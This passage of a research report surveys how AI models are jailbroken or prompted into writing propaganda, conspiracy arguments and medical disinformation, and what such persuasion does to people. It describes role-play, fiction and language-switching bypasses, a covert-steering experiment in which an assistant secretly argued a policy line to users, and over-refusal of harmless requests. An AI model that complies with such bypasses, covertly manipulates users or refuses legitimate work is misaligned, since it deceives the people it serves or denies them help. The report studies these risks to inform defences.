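Anthropic and the government both knew that a bypass existed, but they disagreed partly because they had no common scale for deciding whether it justified withdrawing a model. After the restrictions ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic had worked on the idea with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

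Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to obtain. The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

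Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment and puts the jailbreak at level 0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but one that does so today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon finding would also rate zero.

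This makes sense as a measure of uplift, but it means that any given jailbreak is rated less serious as attackers become able to get more help elsewhere. FAR.AI found that an attacker could break Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards for about $24, so a jailbreak that made Fable 5 only as useful as Grok 4.5 might get a low rating even if the help was dangerous in itself. A company deciding which bug to fix first can reasonably ignore that problem, but a government worried about the total help available to attackers can't. The government may also want to know whether a harmless bypass could lead to a worse one. The draft allows for such judgements but doesn't give a method for making them.

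A common scale would also depend on people reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme for letting anyone submit findings without a confidentiality agreement and report the same jailbreak to other companies. However, the programme doesn't pay for reports and covers only cyber misuse. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

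### What stronger classifiers cost

The new Fable 5 classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocked a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead.

That creates pressure to loosen the safeguards again. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company wanted Fable 5 to answer more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. A more accurate classifier could allow this without letting more harmful requests through. But FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, so its biology result applies to safeguards that Anthropic has since changed, even though the model's name is the same.

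Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals as well as its inputs and outputs. All the weaknesses they found involve known types of attack, which other companies already defend against. If that is right, the weaker results for Grok and Gemini reflect investment decisions more than limits of the technology.

### Harms outside the tests

Nearly all of this evidence concerns weapons and hacking. FAR.AI's five domains don't include disinformation, and the institute's comparison by type of harm only separates biological misuse from everything else. Anthropic's severity scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 don't cover scams that involve no malicious software, although separate classifiers cover some related subjects.

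FAR.AI chose its domains partly because companies have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and hacking, and it infers that a model with weak safeguards there is probably weak elsewhere too. But a model that resists every biological request in a test may still have no special protection against a request for fake political posts. Davies's figure of 10 minutes for other harms suggests this, though Davies doesn't list those harms. Propaganda is also harder to block than biological misuse, because campaign staff, novelists and teachers have ordinary reasons to ask for persuasive political writing.

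## Tests of whether models agree to write propaganda and disinformation

Propagandists often don't need a jailbreak, because many models write misleading political content when asked. How often they do so varies widely. *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, lists vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80% across eight models.

### Plain requests often work

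In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Each week their system collects about a million articles and posts and picks out claims that would do harm if many people believed them. It discards any that a fact-checking model rates as true. The researchers then take 50 claims and ask each model in four ways to write content supporting each one. The simplest request is for a social media post, while the most elaborate gives the model a persona, such as a news influencer. None of the requests mentions disinformation or where the claim came from.

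A reply counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. The researchers also tested the models on 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

| Model | Compliance with state-backed claims | Wrote a post of any kind | Compliance with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 19.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 55.8% | 70% |
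| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 52.8% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 82.7% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 75.7% | 96% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 96% |

Across the models, the simplest request worked most often. A cover story apparently helps an operator little when the request doesn't already look harmful, although four phrasings are far from a thorough search for jailbreaks. Models also differed in how they handled the claims. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, made the claim worse in 62–67% of replies, for example by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol never did this, and softened the claim in 35%.

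### Asking a model to change someone's mind

A model that refuses to help with a crime may still argue in favour of it. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to test for this. APE measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, partly because testing terrorist recruitment on real people would be unethical.

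The tested model receives a statement and an instruction to convince a user of it. A second model, usually GPT-4o, plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. The two exchange messages for only three rounds, because attempts to persuade become rarer as a conversation drifts off its subject. A judging model, also GPT-4o, reads the conversation and decides whether each message from the tested model was an attempt to persuade, while a smaller model checks for refusals. The main results come from the first round.

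The 600 statements fall into six groups of 100. Two groups are harmless facts and opinions, such as cake being better than pie. The other four cover controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as mass murder and human trafficking.

In the 2025 results, every model argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for the controversial and conspiratorial ones. The models differed more on the condemned acts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused to argue for them, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o tried in most. When the researchers turned the same 100 acts into direct requests for help, GPT-4o refused every request, although it had tried to persuade a user in 59 of the 100 cases. Its safety training evidently covered helping with such acts much better than promoting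 them. After the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards through further training, it almost never refused to argue for the acts.

The judging model agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages overall, but on only 77% of those about the condemned acts. When the researchers used other judges and another simulated user, GPT-4o's rate for these acts ranged from 56% to 74%. APE can therefore distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, but it can't reliably rank two models whose rates differ by a few points.

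Newer models came closer to always refusing or always complying. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the condemned acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time without a jailbreak, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate was still 75% after the researchers removed two sentences that might have encouraged it. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% at low reasoning and 25% at high, while the other two models stayed near zero at both.

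The GPT and Claude results show that a company can nearly eliminate this behaviour. But terrorism and mass murder are unusual subjects for an influence operation, and conspiracy theories are a better guide to ordinary disinformation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15–20% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models.

### Propaganda as a style of writing

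In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) extracted the main argument from each of 1,000 news articles, only some of them propaganda, and openly asked three models to write a propaganda-style article on each argument. A detector they had trained to recognise propaganda, which agreed closely with human readers, classified 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. The figure for GPT-4o stayed at 99% when they told it in its standing instructions not to produce propaganda. Some other models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request.

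The researchers also counted rhetorical techniques. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, and "flag-waving" (appeals to national or group pride) than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the humans, and Mistral's model about twice as often. Llama and Mistral used less name-calling. These counts are less reliable than the overall classification. For instance, the flag-waving detector picked up phrases such as "our state" even in a message of sympathy after an earthquake.

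Further training reduced the behaviour. The team gave Llama pairs of articles on the same subject, one propagandistic and one not, and trained it to prefer the second. The best of three training methods cut the share of propaganda from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article from 24.1 to 1.8. However, the team tested the retrained models only on requests for propaganda, so the results don't show whether the models could still write a rousing but honest campaign speech.

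### False health advice

Health claims are easier to judge because medical evidence settles many of them. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) tested five models under standing instructions to answer health questions falsely, in a formal and scientific tone. Each model received ten questions, twice each. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that vaccines cause autism and that HIV spreads through the air. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta answered falsely all 20 times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times.

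In this design, the victim is the patient asking the question, who cannot see the harmful instruction in the system prompt. The 100 answers came from only ten questions and five models, so 88% is a poor estimate of any general rate. But four of the five models, all of which are now old, failed every time, which is strong evidence that their safeguards did not cover instructions given this way.

A follow-up by Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, tested what ordinary users could get from the companies' public chatbots in late November 2025. The researchers submitted 30 direct requests for false health content, 30 that asked the chatbot to play a character and 30 that presented the content as fiction. Two reviewers counted a reply as disinformation only if it presented the false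 claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

| Chatbot | Direct request | Playing a character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |

Gemini's compliance depended almost entirely on manipulation, the opposite of the pattern in InfoOps Bench. The likeliest explanation is that a claim that sunscreen causes cancer is recognisably false, so a model needs some pretext to write it, whereas a fresh political claim gives the model little reason to refuse. Gemini 3 Pro also refused every direct request in the health study, despite complying with nearly all requests in APE. The two tests covered different subjects, and the health study used the public app with its default protections,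 while APE used a different form of access.

Companies' progress has been uneven. Researchers also made the direct requests in 2023, and Copilot rejected all of them but ChatGPT did not. Persistence also helps attackers. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that even the most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, produced medical disinformation in 35 of 50 cases over four rounds of attack.

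### What 18 requests can show

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. The study is mainly about surveillance, but 18 of its 110 prompts concern disinformation and censorship. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 8 of them, or 44.4%, the lowest rate among the study's seven categories. It stayed in character while refusing a role-play request for voter-suppression material.

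Eight cases show that ChatGPT's safeguards had gaps, but they are far too few to estimate how often the safeguards failed. Even if the 18 prompts had been a random sample of disinformation requests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 25% to 66%. But Hussain and Vincent refined the prompts by trial and error against ChatGPT to see what kinds of output it could produce, and they explain that the set was not meant to yield a representative rate.

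The sample can't show whether jailbreaks helped either. ChatGPT complied with 4 of 11 direct prompts and 4 of 7 jailbreaks, but if jailbreaks had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 63% of the time. The direct and jailbreak prompts also asked for different things. One person labelled all the answers, and changing one label would move the overall compliance rate by almost six percentage points. Some answers were hard to classify. For example, when asked about an AI tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help but then described how such a system would track the organisers, which is closer to surveillance than disinformation.

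### Audits by a news-rating company

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 claims from January 2026 and found that more than 28% of replies repeated a falsehood. This figure combines replies to innocent questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and "malign" requests to write something promoting it. NewsGuard argues in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that the mix reflects the full range of real users. That makes sense for a consumer rating, but the average is a poor guide to how chatbots respond to propagandists, who send only malign requests.

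A NewsGuard test of voice assistants shows how much the mix of prompts affects how often an assistant repeats false claims. Across 60 prompts, ChatGPT repeated them 22% of the time and Gemini 23%. On malign prompts alone, ChatGPT did so 50% of the time and Gemini 45%. Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time.

Chatbots do much better when users ask about a claim. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. This is consistent with InfoOps Bench, because a chatbot can correct a claim for one user and write a post promoting it for another. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 44.5% of cases and questioned the claim in 62.5%, so it must have done both in the same reply in at least 7% of cases, and a propagandist could delete the warning from those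 replies.

Some tests cover only elections. Quelle and colleagues cite one, the 2025 election disinformation benchmark DisElect, but argue that a fixed set of claims goes out of date because state campaigns constantly produce new ones.

### Why the rates differ so much

Disinformation depends on an intent to deceive, which is rarely clear from a request, so testers have to use other criteria. The health studies use falsehood, which works for settled science but misses true statements arranged to mislead. InfoOps Bench uses a claim's source and potential harm, so it includes some claims that nobody has shown to be false. Jose and colleagues use style, so their method could flag an emotional but accurate article. APE's most extreme category is based on how immoral the act is, whether or not the model says anything untrue. Because the criteria differ, a model that behaves consistently can do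 well on one test and badly on another.

Models tend to be more cautious when a prompt states a deceptive aim. Several models refused when Jose and colleagues explicitly asked for "propaganda", but a real propagandist can leave the word out. Tests that state the aim in the prompt may therefore make models look safer than they are in practice.

Testers also disagree about what counts as complying. In InfoOps Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be 100% if any post counted as compliance, and Claude Opus 5's would rise from 13.2% to 55.8%. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models for deliberately fallacious arguments, found that about a quarter of Claude's outputs included disclaimers that undercut the argument. When the two models that refused most often did comply, they used a different fallacy from the one requested about half the time. Scoring responses only as "refused" or "complied" would miss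 these behaviors.

The choice of judge is a further problem because most large tests use one model to grade others. In the benchmark described in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge and Claude models took the top places, which raises the suspicion that the grading was biased towards them. However, experts at the Estonian organisation Propastop had validated the judgements. Claude models also did best in InfoOps Bench, even though its judge was a Mistral model, and Mistral's models did worst.

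Results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with about 3% of requests in InfoOps Bench, but its successor, Opus 5, complied with 13.2%. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini's rate varied widely between releases, with no overall trend.

The language of a request can affect how often models comply as much as the choice of model does. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models in eight languages for articles on 440 false claims. For claims about Nigeria, Llama 3.3 complied 69% of the time in English and 100% in Nepali. Rarer languages did not always increase compliance. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in the other languages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier flagged 43% of the requests in English but only 9% in Igbo.

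The same researchers swapped other countries into the claims and found that Llama complied more often when the country was poorer. In English, it complied with 66% of requests about the United States and 83% of those about Eswatini. Some of this gap may come from the method, because a false report of two Marburg virus cases can become plausible, or even true, when the country changes. But compliance was also lowest for the United States among the original claims, which fact-checkers had found to be false.

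### The case against strict refusal

A model could score perfectly on most of these tests by refusing to write about politics at all. But it would then be much less useful to satirists, novelists, debating students, teachers and researchers, who all have good reasons to ask for one-sided or false text. Jose and colleagues, for example, had Llama write propaganda so that they could train it to stop. Persuasion can also be useful, such as when it helps people quit smoking.

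Results on the harmless claims in InfoOps Bench show that caution already has this drawback. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of them, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models complied with 95–97%, but also repeated far more of the state-backed claims. Low compliance can also reflect censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of well-documented claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests.

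Models that refuse more requests aren't always much safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares models on harmless and harmful requests. On one test set, the small model Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests and Baichuan2 about 6%, yet they complied with similar shares of harmful ones, 12% and 13%. Reducing refusals can also lead to more false answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests doubled in a year, after companies made chatbots decline fewer questions and let them search the web.

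Fiction is the hardest case. A blanket exemption for stories would create a loophole, since four of the six health chatbots produced disinformation in at least 80% of the fiction requests. The other two, ChatGPT and Claude, did not, but the test also counted a story with a clear disclaimer as a pass. It included no harmless fiction, so it can't show how well these chatbots would serve a real novelist.

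Softening or correcting a claim is often a better response than refusing, because it gives an honest user something to work from. Khan and colleagues found that having a model check claims against retrieved sources cut its output of false articles by up to 53%, although the benefit varied by language and region. Such checks help less with breaking news, where reliable sources may not exist yet, or with propaganda built from true statements. They also don't stop a propagandist from switching to another model, such as Mistral's Ministral models, which anyone can download and which complied with about nine in ten requests in InfoOps Bench.

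## Experiments on how AI-written falsehoods and persuasion affect people

AI-written propaganda only works if people read it and believe it. Researchers test this by having people read AI-written articles or talk with a chatbot, then asking them what they think. In these experiments, chatbots change opinions more than human experts do, and they can promote a dubious theory about as well as they can refute it. Most of the effect fades within months, and it is far smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

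### Early experiments with written propaganda

The first experiments used short texts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes one in which Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were true. Participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by humans and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

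In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had the model write new articles making the same points. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico. Among people who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who had read the original. When a person improved the instructions and chose the best of three outputs, agreement rose to 52.7%. But respondents answered straight after reading, without seeing opposing arguments, so the results are better evidence of the text's quality than of its lasting influence.

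*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. In absolute terms, conversation added about three points on a 100-point scale.

### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

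Four experiments with 3,996 American adults tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it argues against a conspiracy theory than when it argues for one. Each participant named a theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers instructed the chatbot, at random, to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again after the conversation.

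In the first experiment, a jailbreak-tuned version of GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o complied almost as often and changed beliefs about as much, so removing its safeguards gave a propagandist very little advantage. The standard model's compliance is consistent with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which most models of that generation argued for conspiracy theories on request.

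These experiments had no control group that talked about something unrelated, so some of the change in belief in either direction might have happened anyway. The firmest result is the gap of almost 26 points between people who heard opposite arguments. The gap varied by theory, at 38.7 points for the idea that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive US military base. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

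In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This instruction cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and left debunking as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only a little over half that of the jailbreak-tuned version.

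The remaining effect seems to come from true but suggestive facts presented without context. In the earlier experiments, too, most of the claims the chatbot made in support of a conspiracy theory were accurate.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with their normal safeguards. The instructions openly allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief when told to promote the theory |
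|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the conspiracy theory and argued against it, which reduced people's belief in it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had seldom refused to promote conspiracy theories in the Attempt to Persuade Eval. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards, or the explicit permission to lie may have made the newer model more likely to refuse. A leading model can be very persuasive in general and still decline to promote conspiracy theories.

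Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but persuaded people at least as much. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Hackenburg and colleagues had found something similar when they tested this directly in their 2025 experiments. When they told a version of Meta's Llama to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After conversations debunking the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22.2. After conversations promoting the theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was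 quite statistically significant. An influence operation that relies on ordinary people to spread its message would therefore gain less than the changes in private belief suggest. For ethical reasons nobody published anything, so these results show only what people said they would do.

### What corrections can undo

Everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory then talked with a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims. This typically left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. The result is encouraging, but few corrections in real life are as good. The second chatbot had a full transcript of the first conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions, and it reached every participant within minutes. Because everyone was corrected, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

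Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking under harder conditions, when few facts were available. They recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and ran the experiments within 11 days of each event. In both cases, a debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a static list of the known facts.

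The evidence on longer-term effects is mixed. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later, although they slightly reduced general belief in conspiracies.

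### AI against expert persuaders

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was at least as effective as non-expert humans at influencing people. In one of the studies they reviewed, people's answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after a conversation with AI, compared with 9 points after one with a human.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tested AI against much stronger human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited world championship debaters, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The experts prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. In 18,978 text conversations, either an expert or an AI model tried to persuade members of the public, who were not told which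 they were talking to.

AI moved opinions on British policy questions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, roughly 6 points more than either the debaters or the canvassers did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. This narrowed the gap to about 4 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers can't tell whether each claim persuades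 people a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include one that suits the listener, or whether people take many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Whether people felt that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Deliberate fabrication did not make models more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the methods work.

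Smaller models can also be persuasive. In the same 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. With that help, a small open-weight version of Llama moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous year.

The contest with experts suited fast writers. The human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start a message while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a door-to-door canvasser might do better.

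### From opinions to actions

People give up nothing by changing a rating on a scale, so researchers have also tested whether persuasion changes what they do. In the contest with the canvassers, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. People who had talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

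Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

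Across models and strategies, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on people's opinions and the effect on whether they signed a petition. For example, instructions to supply information about the issue were among the best at increasing support for a petition, but the worst of eight strategies at producing signatures. The researchers had only 15 combinations to compare in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

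In an exploratory analysis, they also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If that holds up, it may be easier for an influence operation to get sympathisers to act than to convert opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would miss much of its effect.

### What the laboratory leaves out

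Nearly all of these experiments paid people for their attention. In the contest with human experts, conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is a long time to spend on a stranger's political argument. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that many people will continue such a conversation once it has started, but it doesn't show how many would start one unpaid.

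Volunteers for an online study are also more willing to listen than most people. The conspiracy experiments selected people who were undecided, and so easier to sway in either direction. Outside a study, people can ignore a source they distrust, and they often have firm views on the political subjects that matter most to propagandists.

Many experiments measure opinions within minutes, and when researchers have checked later, much of the effect has gone. One month after talking with GPT-4o, people in the 2025 experiments retained 36–42% of the original change. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children. The remaining 1.9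 points are still notable after a single conversation months earlier, because they are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

Finally, participants usually hear only one side, without the competing views they would encounter in an election campaign. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments show that a single good reply can make a large difference.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

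In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed some of these artificial conditions by building a general-purpose assistant, similar to ChatGPT, and recruiting American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

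The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on this measure the effect could be zero. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

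One obstacle was that the assistant had few opportunities to mention the policy. The researchers had chosen a subject that touches on work and money, and expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, but by the end 40% of the group had still never seen a mention of the policy. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

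Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference, however. The covert instructions increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the argument reached. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on people who were exposed accounts for a factor of about five.

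The covert mentions were brief, which made them weaker arguments. The sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably also contributed to the gap between 21 points and 1, because people answered the survey immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert mention, when some of the effect had probably faded. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours, the average effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues made that comparison after seeing the data, and it does not prove that timing caused the difference.

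Another test, during the first four weeks, fell between the two. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to present it favourably. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So covert persuasion can work if people spend a whole conversation on the subject, but it is difficult to get them to do that without revealing the purpose.

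Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

Many Americans have no fixed view on universal basic income, so a covert campaign about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably have less effect than the experiment did. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources, which might have a larger effect. The experiment is closer to a company secretly manipulating its own customers than to a foreign propagandist, who usually cannot alter the assistant people already use.

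### Is reach the real limit?

Several researchers argue that better writing does little for propagandists because writing was never their main difficulty. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper but gives bad actors no new capabilities. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, adds that political views are hard to shift, people are sceptical of political messages, and every message competes for scarce attention. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, point out that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear.

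The elections are good evidence against a dramatic effect but weaker evidence against a small one, which could easily go unnoticed among the other influences on a vote. They are also weak evidence about models released since. The covert steering experiment supports the argument more directly, because its designers controlled the assistant and paid people to use it, yet still struggled to get their message across. Real influence operations have neither advantage, and most of those that AI companies have exposed reached few people.

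The main reply is that AI changes the form of propaganda as well as its price. A chatbot can hold thousands of patient, well-informed conversations at once, while a troll farm could never afford one with every voter. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter this way would cost $48–$74, including the cost of recruiting participants, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But it also finds that ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand, because a campaign can draw only so many people into a conversation. The risk could grow as more people use chatbots.

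For now, chatbots have little opportunity to persuade voters because few people talk to them about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. These small shares can still represent many people because the total number of conversations is very large, but those who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

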